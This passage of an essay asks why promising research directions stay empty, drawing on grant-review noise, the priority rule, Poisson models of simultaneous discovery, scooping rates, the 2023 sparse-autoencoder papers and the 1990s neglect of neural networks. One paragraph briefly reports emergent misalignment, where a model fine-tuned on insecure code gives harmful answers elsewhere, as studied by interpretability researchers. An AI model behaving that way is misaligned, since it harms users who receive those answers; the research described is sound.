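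Individual scores were also very noisy. Differences between proposals explained only about 26% of the variation in scores. Ranking the proposals by the closest expert's score alone, instead of the average of all reviewers' scores, would have moved each one by about 32 places out of 150. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier work that found applicants drop a third to a half of rejected projects. Some directions must be empty today because one such panel turned down the only person who had proposed them.

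### The price of changing topic

Researchers may not change topics even when they are offered money to do so. A biologist who switches has to learn a new literature, buy different equipment, and compete with people who have worked on the subject for years. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses scientists' responses to NIH grants for particular topics to estimate how hard it is to switch, and finds that it takes a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to work on even marginally different topics.

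Estimates of how much money it takes to move a scientist differ. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the abstract of Myers's draft, in which he wrote that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The abstract of the published version doesn't include that figure. A later summary by the American Council on Science and Health gives a much smaller one, an award about 65% larger than the scientist could have had for staying put. The two figures may measure different things, and it would be unwise to rely on either, but both imply that even a small move is expensive.

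When it is hard for researchers to switch directions, a lack of researchers is weaker evidence against a direction, just as it is when there is a barrier to entry. A direction can be better than everything its potential researchers are doing now and still stay empty, because it isn't better by enough to justify the switch. Doctoral students who have yet to choose a subject can presumably enter much more easily. If students have looked at a direction and gone elsewhere, that should count against it more than if professors have.

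The NIH's topic-specific grants attracted researchers, but according to ACSH many of them went back to their main interests when the money ran out. Myers was fairly positive about such grants. He found that they seemed to attract more productive scientists, whose extra output might more than cover the additional cost.

### Whether resources reach the right people

A good direction can also lack researchers because the person best able to pursue it has no time or money. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, tried to estimate how far American science is from giving its resources to the people who would use them best. It is hard to measure how much knowledge a researcher produces, so they used a survey that asked professors at about 150 institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The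 median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding, and $68 to avoid an hour of administration.

Someone who would give up a lot of salary for research funding presumably expects to achieve a lot with it. Bertolotti and colleagues used a model of how researchers divide their time to turn professors' answers about this trade-off into estimates of how productive the professors believed themselves to be. By these estimates, a researcher at the 90th percentile within a major field was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th.

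They then compared people's actual funding and time with what the model would give them. The correlations were mostly between 0.4 and 0.8, so more productive researchers do tend to get more, as you would expect if the system works moderately well. But in the model, moving the existing resources to the people who could use them best raised total output by about 160%.

Bertolotti and colleagues regard that figure as an upper bound. It depends on professors' answers about hypothetical choices and their opinions of their own ability, so overconfident people would look like neglected talent. The estimate is about who gets resources, so it doesn't show whether researchers are working on the right topics. It does make one explanation for an empty direction more believable, that someone suitable has considered it and would like to pursue it but spends the week teaching and applying for grants.

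### Credit for coming first

All these obstacles leave gaps, but researchers also have a reason to look for them. The priority rule is the custom of crediting a discovery to whoever makes it first. It makes a crowded approach less attractive, because each researcher taking that approach is unlikely to be first.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that researchers' desire for fame can be good for science. If they cared only about truth, they might all choose the approach that the evidence favours, and nobody would try the second best, which sometimes turns out to be right. Researchers who also want fame will spread out across approaches. Michael Strevens developed the argument in 2003 around the priority rule, which rewards only the first person to make a discovery. He pointed out that the rule makes sense because society gains very little when somebody discovers the same thing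 a second time.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Six researchers want to solve the same problem, and there are two approaches to it. There is a 60% chance that approach A can work, a 20% chance that B can, and a 20% chance that neither can. Anyone using an approach that can work has an even chance of solving the problem, independently of the others. If *n* people work on A, the probability that they solve it is

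0.6 × (1 − ½ⁿ)

which is 30% for one person, 45% for two and 52.5% for three. Each additional person adds half as much as the previous one. For B, replace 0.6 with 0.2.

If all six pick the likelier approach, A, they have a 59% chance of solving the problem. Now suppose each of them instead wants the credit, and everyone who succeeds with an approach is equally likely to have been first. Each of the six on A has a 9.8% chance of getting the credit. Someone who moved to B would be the only one working on it and would have a 10% chance, so one of them moves.

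| People on A | People on B | Chance of a solution | Chance of credit for each person on A | Chance of credit for each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 59.1% | 9.8% | – |
| 5 | 1 | 68.1% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 71.3% | 14.1% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 70.0% | 17.5% | 5.8% |

Nobody follows her, because a second person on B would have a 7.5% chance of the credit and can get 11.6% by staying on A. The wish for credit has raised the chance of a solution from 59% to 68% without anyone directing the group.

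But the best division is four on A and two on B. A fifth person on A adds less than two percentage points to the chance of a solution, yet has an 11.6% chance of the credit, most of which would otherwise have gone to the other four. On B the same person would add five points. The economists Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani make this objection more generally in their work on the direction of innovation. In their model, many problems are open at once and researchers race to solve them. Because researchers ignore what their rivals lose when beaten, too many compete for the most rewarding problems, while less rewarding ones that deserve some attention get too little. The evidence on simultaneous discovery bears on how intense such races are in practice.

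The same reasoning can leave an approach with no researchers. If the chance that B can work were 15% instead of 20%, and everything else about A and B stayed the same, the first person to move to B would have a 7.5% chance of the credit. That is less than the 9.8% available on A, so all six would stay on A, even though moving two of them to B would raise the chance of a solution from 59% to 67.5%.

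Here B is empty even though all six researchers have examined it and judged its chances correctly. They would lose nothing by switching approaches, no panel has refused them, and no eminent figure is deterring them. A newcomer who finds B empty can infer that it offers less credit than A. If she mainly wants the problem solved, she should still work on B, because she would raise the chance of a solution by 7.5 percentage points there and by less than half a point as the seventh person on A.

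## Simultaneous discovery and the ideas nobody finds

When researchers compete for the same credit, more than one of them may make the discovery. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at evolution by natural selection, and Bell and Gray applied for telephone patents at almost the same time. Sociologists call a discovery made independently by two or more people or groups a multiple, and one made only once a singleton. If most discoveries are multiples, a good research direction shouldn't go without researchers for long, because if one person passes it over, another is likely to pursue it.

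William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 multiples in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). The sociologist Robert Merton examined 264 in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). Of these, 179 had two independent discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, and 17 had five or more.

*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes the hypothesis Merton drew from such cases, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that the singletons are what needs explaining. One of his examples is Henry Cavendish, who left unpublished many discoveries that other scientists later made without knowing of his work. Merton also thought that scientists' behaviour supported him, because they worry about priority when they expect somebody else to make the same discovery soon. On this view, as the historian John Hedley Brooke explains it, a singleton is a discovery that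 others would also have made if the first publication had not forestalled them.

Two years later, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) was more careful about inevitability. He argued that a discovery is inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had identified well. Historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so they can't say how many researchers a problem needs before somebody will probably solve it. He therefore criticised funders who wanted to eliminate "wasteful duplication", because paying only one group to work on each hard problem might prevent the first discovery as well as the second.

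### Counting what nobody found

A list of multiples contains only ideas that somebody found. To estimate how many ideas everyone missed, we need a model of how discoverers spread across the available ideas. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men reaching at random for a thousand apples on a tree. Some men will reach for the same apple, which will leave other apples untouched.

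The number of hands on each apple approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for how often something happens when there are many independent chances of it and each is small. If the average number of finders per idea is μ, the probability that an idea has exactly *k* finders is

P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

The model covers only findable ideas, meaning good ones that people could reach with the knowledge and tools of the time. With an average of one finder per idea, these ideas divide as follows.

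| Independent finders | Share of findable ideas |
|---|---|
| None | 36.8% |
| One | 36.8% |
| Two | 18.4% |
| Three | 6.1% |
| Four or more | 1.9% |

About 26% of the findable ideas have several finders, and 37% have none. If we count only the ideas that somebody found, 42% have several finders, which would misleadingly look like strong evidence that discoveries are inevitable.

We can estimate μ from the multiples alone. In a Poisson distribution, the number of triplets divided by the number of doublets is μ/3. Merton's ratio is 51/179, or 0.285, so μ is about 0.85. At that value, 43% of findable ideas have no finder, 36% have one and 21% have several.

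The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested the model in the 1970s. According to his *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his papers, the Poisson distribution can predict almost all the variation in the number of discoverers, both in Merton's collection and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded that a large proportion of possible discoveries must be total failures. In a second study, of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, he compared chance, the spirit of the times, and individual genius as explanations, and found that chance did best and the spirit of the times came second.

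So multiples can be common even while people miss a great many good ideas. But this doesn't mean that 37% of empty directions are good, since most of the ideas that nobody pursues are bad ones. Take the earlier invented figure of one good direction in ten, and suppose that nobody ever pursues a bad one. If good directions have a 37% chance of having no finder, the probability that an empty direction is good is

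(0.1 × 0.37) / (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9) = 3.9%

That is less than half the original 10%. Even if researchers miss many ideas, you should usually be suspicious of a direction nobody is working on.

### What the lists leave out

The estimate depends on what counts as the same discovery. Thomas Edison, Joseph Swan and Alexander Lodygin all have a claim to the light bulb. Their work counts as a triplet if the discovery is "a lamp that glows when current heats something inside it", but it may count as three singletons if the discovery is a particular design that could be manufactured and sold. When historians describe discoveries more loosely, each one has more finders and fewer ideas seem to go unfound. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports a similar complaint from critics, who say that, on close inspection, some discoveries fit the idea of a multiple much more easily than others.

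The lists are also incomplete, and the omissions are probably not random. Simonton suspected that the lists greatly undercount multiples, especially those with few contributors. This is plausible, since losing one obscure discoverer from the record turns a doublet into a singleton, while a triplet would still count as a multiple. Suppose that Merton found all the triplets but only half of the doublets. The true ratio of triplets to doublets would then be 51/358, the mean would be 0.43, and 65% of findable ideas would have no finder.

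The most serious problem is that some ideas are much easier to find than others. Suppose that one findable idea in five is conspicuous, with an average of one finder, and the other four are obscure, with an average of 0.1. The obscure ideas hardly ever have two or three finders, so they barely affect the ratio of triplets to doublets. Someone who used that ratio would estimate a mean of 0.92 finders per idea and conclude that 40% of ideas go unfound, when the correct figure is 80%.

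Merton's counts suggest that real ideas differ in this way. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.85, scaled to match his doublets, predicts about two discoveries with five or more finders, but he counted 17.

The model's good overall fit hides this, because most of the variation in the lists comes from doublets outnumbering everything else. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found a similar pattern in more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as multiples if the papers independently displaced the same earlier work in later citations. The number of papers per discovery had a long tail, which they present as a challenge to the Poisson model. They still agree with Merton that discoveries grow out of their historical context.

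The table below shows how much each assumption matters. The last column again starts from 10% and supposes that nobody pursues bad ideas.

| Assumption | Findable ideas with no finder | Chance that an idea with no finder is good |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 1 | 37% | 3.9% |
| Mean of 0.85, from Merton's counts | 43% | 4.5% |
| Mean of 0.43, if Merton missed half the doublets | 65% | 6.8% |
| One idea in five has a mean of 1, the rest 0.1 | 80% | 8.1% |

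In the last row, finding that nobody has pursued an idea hardly changes its chances of success. Very different mechanisms can produce similar numbers of doublets and triplets but different numbers of ideas that nobody finds, so we can't use lists of multiples to work out which row is closest to the truth.

### How often scientists are scooped

A better approach is to start with all the work in a field and count how much of it someone else was also doing. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to do this. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Although 63% had been scooped at least once in their careers, only 1.2% said they had already been scooped on their current project. If the average project was half finished, the chance of being scooped on any one project was about 2.5%.

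Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein got a similar figure for structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Scientists usually submit each finished structure to a shared database before publication, and the database keeps it confidential until the paper appears. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had worked on the same protein without relying on anyone's memory. From 1999 to 2017, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

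Michaël Bikard's search for "idea twins" in PubMed is harder to turn into a rate. He reasoned that two papers probably report the same discovery if later authors keep citing them in the same brackets. His algorithm found 10,927 pairs, many published back to back in the same journal issue. These pairs include fewer than one in a thousand of PubMed's 29.3 million papers, but the method can only detect a pair if both papers have at least five citations and the full text of several papers citing them is available. The figure for US patents is even lower. Until 2013 the patent office held a special proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention, and it decided only 1,329 cases between 1998 and 2014, or about 0.02% of the patents involved.

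These rates are far below the 37% to 42% of discoveries that the Poisson model predicts with a mean near one. To match Hill and Stein's 2.9%, the mean would have to be about 0.06, and 94% of findable ideas would go unfound. We shouldn't take that estimate literally, because once a team publishes a structure, others have little reason to work it out again. A count of simultaneous discoveries therefore leaves out everyone who would have made the discovery later, which is Merton's point about forestalled multiples.

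Clancy tries to allow for this by asking what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing it each year, the probability that nobody does so within twenty years is between 54% and 67%. If 2% to 3% is instead the chance over each two-year project, the probability rises to between 74% and 82%. The calculation assumes the chance stays constant, but it might well rise as people learn more about the surrounding area.

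It also assumes that all ideas are equally attractive, which Hill and Stein's data contradict. They used information that scientists had before starting work to predict how many citations each protein structure would receive, and found many more teams on the promising ones. The most popular group of related proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If an idea that looks important has a 10% chance of discovery each year, it has only a 12% chance of going unfound for twenty years. Clancy concludes that the ideas most at risk of going unfound are those whose importance becomes clear only after discovery.

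For someone considering an unworked direction, it therefore matters whether its value would have been obvious to other people. If the direction again has a 10% chance of being good at the start, and nobody takes up bad ones, twenty years without researchers lower that chance to 1.3% when a good direction would have attracted somebody at a rate of 10% a year, but only to 6.3% when the rate is 2.5%. After five years, the figures are 6.2% and 8.9%. These rates come from single papers and projects. A direction contains many possible projects, so somebody is more likely to stumble into it than into any one of them.

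Hill and Stein also found that most of the scooped scientists still published, and that their papers received only about 20% fewer citations than the winners' did. In the earlier example of six researchers and two approaches, one person left the likelier approach because the winner took all the credit. If everyone who solved the problem received at least 80% of the full credit, each person on approach A could expect at least 24% of it, compared with 10% on B, and nobody would move. A milder penalty for coming second therefore gives scientists less reason to try neglected approaches. Hill and Stein studied scientists who had finished their work before they learned of the rival paper, and the penalty is probably harsher for people who start after somebody else has published.

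### Ideas that stayed unfound for decades

Politics has occasionally separated researchers long enough to show what one group would miss without the other. During the First World War, scientists on each side received enemy journals more than a year late. Clancy describes a study by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, who compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that their topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. If the same discoveries had been inevitable everywhere, the two groups should have kept working on much the same things.

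The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for much longer. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When the barriers came down, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. America had many able mathematicians, yet they had done almost no work in this productive area. But the arrival of Soviet ideas didn't obviously transform American mathematics. The total number of papers and their citations changed little, perhaps because the most important Soviet results had already reached America or because Americans had found them independently.

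In his 2024 post *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss alignment, for discoveries that would have come much later without the people who made them. These are the opposite of the cases on Merton's list, but the answers have a similar weakness. People suggest the cases they remember, and usually nobody can check how much later someone else would have made the discovery.

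Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance are an exception, because they were neglected for decades. Mendel published in 1866 and few scientists took notice. In 1900 three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, each reported similar results. A historian could list this as a multiple and cite it as evidence that the discovery was inevitable, although Mendel's paper had been available for 34 years. Merton noted that such cases are common, and thought one benefit of multiples is that several announcements are harder to overlook than one.

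### Sparse autoencoders in 2023

Alignment research has a well-known case of simultaneous discovery. To understand a language model, researchers can record the activity of its artificial neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many neurons. The patterns overlap, so no single neuron corresponds to a feature.

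A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate these patterns. It converts a record of the model's activity, *x*, into a longer list of numbers, *f*, and then tries to reconstruct *x* from that list. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where *x̂* is the reconstruction and λ sets how heavily the training penalises large entries in the list. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second pushes most of the entries to zero. The few that remain active on a given piece of text often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as DNA sequences or legal language.

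Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* on 15 September 2023. Nineteen days later, Trenton Bricken, Adly Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which also applied sparse autoencoders, to a small language model of their own. In separate experiments, both groups found that the features the autoencoders learned were easier to interpret than individual neurons.

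They had not come up with the idea independently, though. In September 2022, Anthropic researchers had published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which suggested looking for hidden features with sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture reported that a sparse autoencoder could recover known features from artificial data. Both reports were available to everyone involved, and Sharkey was also an author of the September 2023 paper.

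The two 2023 papers count as nearly two independent pieces of evidence that the method worked, because each group did its own experiments. They are much weaker evidence that the field quickly finds good directions by itself. The Poisson model assumes that finders arrive independently, but a public clue brings several at once, so clues can make both multiple discoveries and missed ideas more common. Suppose that half of all findable ideas get a clue and have an average of two finders, while the other half get no clue and no finders. The overall mean is still one, but the share of ideas that go unfound rises from 37% to 57%, and the share with more than one finder rises from 26% to 30%.

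Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen and colleagues had made an earlier attempt in 2021, using dictionary learning, a close relative of the method, to find interpretable features in the language model BERT. Few alignment researchers took up the approach until after the 2022 reports, which connected it to a problem they already wanted to solve.

A similar coincidence followed in 2025. That February, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In June, two groups published explanations within about a week of each other. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal activity that they could remove to suppress much of the bad behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to find features resembling a misaligned persona,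 which they could strengthen or weaken to control the effect. Both groups had started from the published February result, and it took them about four months to explain it.

A newcomer who finds an empty direction can therefore ask whether anyone has published a clue that points to it. If a widely read paper did so two years ago and nobody followed it up, the lack of researchers is fairly strong evidence against the direction. The evidence is much weaker if the clue is in an obscure paper or the newcomer has only just noticed it.

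## Neural networks from the 1990s to 2012

Unlike Yudkowsky's bright rooms, which hardly anyone had considered, neural networks were extremely popular in the early 1990s, and then most of the researchers who knew about them moved on to other methods. In 2012 a neural network won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin, and the approach has dominated AI ever since. People often cite the episode to show that a whole field can abandon a correct direction.

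A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells and arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on an output. To train the network, you show it examples and change the weights to reduce its errors. The standard method, backpropagation, works backwards from the error through the layers to calculate how every weight should change. With millions of weights, changing one at a time and checking whether the answers improved would be far too slow.

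A support vector machine (SVM) also learns from examples. It separates two classes by drawing a boundary between them, and it chooses the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. If *xᵢ* is an example, *yᵢ* is +1 or −1 depending on its class, and the boundary is where w·x + b = 0, training minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The first term widens the gap. The second penalises examples that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side of the boundary, and *C* sets how heavily. A function called a kernel allows the boundary to curve.

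### How far the field emptied

The most quoted evidence of the neglect is *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, a 2003 paper by three Microsoft researchers, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt. They wrote that neural networks had "fallen out of favor" over the previous five years. They also reported that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while papers with "support vector machines" in the title were more likely to be.

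The remark includes no figures, and the correlation can't show that the reviewers were unfair. If the best researchers had already switched to SVMs, the remaining papers on neural networks may have been weaker. Still, a student choosing a subject in 2000 would have noticed that the field was moving away from neural networks.

A few small groups kept working on neural networks. Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, joined Geoffrey Hinton's lab at the University of Toronto in the early 2000s. He told Toronto Life that the lab had about ten students, at a time when jobs and funding in AI were scarce. An unusual number of the remaining enthusiasts worked in Canada. BloombergQuint's *Apple and Its Rivals Bet Their Futures on These Men's Dreams* attributes this partly to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a mostly publicly funded body that paid for neural-network research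 when it was "anything but fashionable".

CIFAR had supported Hinton since 1987. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) describes how Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR in 2004 to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. The budget was about $10 million over ten years, or less than $70,000 a year for each of the roughly fifteen people who came to the meeting where the group asked for the money. Mel Silverman, who recommended the programme to CIFAR, was a physician by training, and most computer scientists at the time thought the idea was crazy. This fits Boudreau and colleagues' finding that in medical research, the reviewers closest to a subject gave its proposals the lowest scores.

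The programme's first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants. According to CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, the institute renewed the programme in 2008, four years before the result that made it famous.

Some researchers were always working on neural networks, though. Geoffrey Hinton spent 1998 to 2001 setting up a new research unit at University College London, according to CIFAR's short biography of him. Simard and colleagues had the backing of a large company. By 1998, a commercial system that used neural networks was reading several million bank cheques a day.

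### Good reasons to leave

SVMs had better theory behind them. Training an SVM means minimising a quantity, and training can't get stuck above the lowest value, so two people who use the same data and settings will get the same answer. Mathematicians had also proved limits on how much worse an SVM was likely to do on new examples than on its training examples. Neural networks with several layers had no comparably useful guarantee. Training could settle on a poor set of weights, and the outcome depended on the starting weights and on many settings that people learned to choose from experience. Simard and colleagues reported a widespread belief that good results required "arcane black magic".

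The rivals were also at least as accurate on many problems. Even Hinton, the best-known champion of neural networks, lists the 1990s as a defeat in his talk slides, *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, because other machine-learning methods worked better on datasets of modest size.

His slides give no error rates, but Simard and colleagues collected some for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Researchers often enlarged the training set with distorted copies of the digits. Simple distortions shift, rotate or slant a digit. Simard and colleagues invented elastic distortions, which imitate the wobble of a writer's hand. Some of the networks in the table are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image and can recognise a stroke wherever it appears.

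| Method | Distortions | Error on test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain two-layer neural network, 1998 | Simple | 1.6% |
| SVM | Simple | 1.4% |
| LeNet-5, a convolutional network, 1998 | Simple | 0.8% |
| Virtual SVM, a refined version | Simple | 0.6% |
| Simard and colleagues' convolutional network, 2003 | Simple | 0.6% |
| Simard and colleagues' convolutional network, 2003 | Elastic | 0.4% |

With simple distortions, the best SVM and the best neural network tied at an error rate of 0.6%. The record of 0.4% came from adding elastic distortions, and the paper lists no SVM trained with those. A reader could reasonably have concluded that neural networks were about as good as SVMs and more trouble to use. Simard and colleagues thought engineers had avoided convolutional networks because they were so complicated to program, and much of their paper explains how to make programming them easier.

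Networks with many layers also needed more examples and more computing power than most researchers had. Simard and colleagues noted that hardware had become about thirty times faster in eight years, which let them make hundreds of passes through the training data. They suspected that some of the notorious tricks had only been ways to cope with slow computers.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) attributes the slow acceptance of neural networks mostly to the computers of the time. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the hardware and software of the day, not because it is better than the alternatives. In her view, neural networks repeatedly lost this lottery. She dates the first version of backpropagation to 1963 and deep convolutional networks to 1982, and researchers had combined the two by 1989. Yet most of the field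 took about three decades to accept deep networks as a promising direction.

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor, or CPU, can carry out almost any list of instructions, but it works through them in sequence and fetches its data from memory through one narrow channel. A deep network soon used up that channel's capacity. Multiplying grids breaks down into many small sums that don't depend on one another, so a machine that does thousands of them at once is far better suited. In a series of essays from the early 1980s, which Hinton helped to edit, researchers were already arguing that neural networks would need massively parallel machines.

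Hardly anyone built hardware specifically for neural networks. Ordinary processors improved so quickly that they soon overtook most specialized designs, so manufacturers had little reason to take the risk. Several neural network chips appeared around 1990, but they had too few customers to fund improved versions. Most of the specialized machines that were built were for symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programmers write down knowledge as explicit rules. The main AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, also suited symbolic AI.

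Video games eventually paid for hardware that suited neural networks. A graphics processing unit (GPU) draws pictures by doing many simple sums in parallel, and in the 2000s researchers began using GPUs to train neural networks. Hooker notes that learning to recognise cats took 16,000 CPU cores in a 2012 Google paper, but two CPU cores and four GPUs in a paper from the following year.

Hooker's argument explains the timing of neural networks' success well, but it is harder to apply to other ideas. She admits that we can rarely know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. We also know about this case only because neural networks eventually succeeded. An idea that has lacked suitable hardware for fifty years looks just like one that would fail on any machine. Symbolic AI had its own languages and purpose-built computers, including those of a large Japanese national project,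 and still lost, so suitable hardware can't have been enough by itself. Hooker agrees that a breakthrough needs several things to go right at once.

She expects hardware to become a bigger obstacle for unusual ideas. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers. Hinton's later capsule networks, for example, ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that chips designed for the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful, pointing out that researchers can also influence hardware and advising them to develop algorithms for machines that are not yet widely available. Anyone considering a neglected direction can at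 least check whether it runs badly on today's chips and whether anybody is building chips that would suit it better.

### Graphics cards and ImageNet

Neural networks had started to recover before 2012. In 2009 Hinton's students trained one to identify the basic sounds of speech, and by his account it beat everything that companies had produced in three decades. *Canada helped lay the foundations for today's AI boom* (Hemmadi, 2023) reports that Microsoft and IBM then each took one of the students as an intern. A third, Navdeep Jaitly, offered the method to the Canadian company that made the BlackBerry phone, which turned him down. He went instead to Google, which built the technology into its Android phones. The story relies on Hinton's recollection, but it suggests that at least three large companies acted quickly once the results were good.

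*Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) then reported an error rate of 0.35% on MNIST, half that of the best plain network of 2003, which also used elastic distortions. The new network was plain too, and its designers trained it with what they called "good old" backpropagation. They had added more layers, more units and many distorted digits, and they used graphics cards to handle the extra computation. This is some of the clearest evidence that a shortage of computing power had been holding neural networks back, because the algorithm was decades old.

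Photographs of everyday objects are much harder to classify than digits, and researchers had no large labelled collection of them for training. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li spent more than two years building one, called ImageNet. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, she ignored negative feedback and strained her research budget, and the dataset received little attention in the first couple of years after its 2009 release. An annual contest used part of ImageNet, with about 1.2 million training images in a thousand categories, roughly twenty times as many images as MNIST has.

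In 2012 Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, another of Hinton's students, entered the contest with an eight-layer convolutional network, later called AlexNet, which they had trained on two graphics cards made for gamers. Each program could make five guesses per image. AlexNet got all five wrong on 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. On MNIST the best methods had been fractions of a percentage point apart, but this gap of eleven points was too large to dismiss. Most of the computer-vision field soon switched to neural networks. In March 2013 Google paid about $44 million for a company that consisted of Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever.

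### Whether the neglect was unjust

Accounts differ on how badly the field had treated neural networks. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes the history of AI as a long conflict in which the symbolic camp "mocked and ostracized" neural networks. That conflict doesn't fully explain the 1990s, because the methods doing well at NIPS, such as SVMs, also learned from data. In his slides, Hinton blames symbolic AI for the defeat of neural networks in the 1960s, but other learning methods for their defeat in the 1990s. A researcher who gave up neural networks for SVMs was choosing between two methods with the same purpose, and had test results to base the choice on.

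The historian Thomas Haigh is sceptical of the usual story of an "AI winter", in which research froze for lack of money and interest. His column *Between the Booms* (2024) argues that AI became more interesting after people stopped caring about it. It adds that, until recently, people would have classed neural networks as machine learning or big data rather than AI. AI's bad reputation in those years is therefore a poor guide to how much useful work researchers were doing on machine learning. Even Simard and colleagues, who wanted people to return to neural networks, blamed the decline on a reputation for difficulty and didn't accuse anyone of hostility.

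On this evidence, most researchers had good reasons to leave neural networks, but too many left. In the earlier example of six researchers and two approaches, the group did best when two people worked on the approach that was a third as likely to work as the other. CIFAR kept some people working on neural networks for about $1 million a year, which looks cheap even if you ignore how well it turned out.

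### Right, but early

Three claims about this case are easy to confuse: that neural networks were the right direction, that they were already the right direction in the 1990s, and that someone starting out in 1998 would have gained by working on them.

Neural networks were the right direction in the long run, since they went on to beat the alternatives at recognising speech, classifying images and translating text. Hinton had predicted something like this in *Scientific American* in 1992, writing that research on artificial networks would "sooner or later" converge on the methods that evolution had discovered, and that many new applications would then become feasible. The applications took about twenty years to arrive, and it is hard to plan a career around a prediction with no date.

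Whether they were right at the time depends on the task. Neural networks could already read cheques in 1998, but they could not have learned to recognise everyday objects as AlexNet did, because nobody had the images or the computers. If hardware kept improving at the rate Simard and colleagues reported, it became about 400 times faster between 1998 and 2012. At that rate, a training run that took a week in 2012 would have taken about eight years in 1998, or longer if the 2012 run used GPUs.

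A direction that is too early can look the same as a wrong one to everyone who examines it. Suppose, with invented figures again, that 10% of candidate directions are good and ready to work on, another 10% are good but too early, and the rest are wrong. Researchers take up 30% of the ready directions they examine, but only 5% of the early ones and 5% of the wrong ones, because both give disappointing results. If ten researchers independently examine a direction and none takes it up, the probabilities change as follows.

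| The direction is | Before anyone looks | After ten looks without take-up |
|---|---|---|
| Good and ready | 10% | 0.5% |
| Good but early | 10% | 11.1% |
| Wrong | 80% | 88.4% |

After the ten looks, the direction is almost certainly not ready, but it is slightly more likely to be early. To tell whether a direction is early or wrong, you have to know why people rejected it and whether those reasons will last. In 1998, a researcher could expect computers to keep getting faster and data to become more plentiful. Faster computers would not supply the missing mathematical guarantees, but people cared less about guarantees once neural networks were beating other methods by eleven percentage points.

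Supporters of almost any failed idea can claim that the technology isn't ready, so the claim is more credible if they can say what is missing, how fast it is becoming available, and whether the idea already works better with a little more of it. Simard and colleagues had evidence of this kind in 2003. Their plain network had an error rate of 1.6% when trained on the original digits, 1.1% when they added simple distortions, and 0.7% with elastic ones. A method that keeps improving with more examples has a good chance of overtaking other methods when examples become plentiful.

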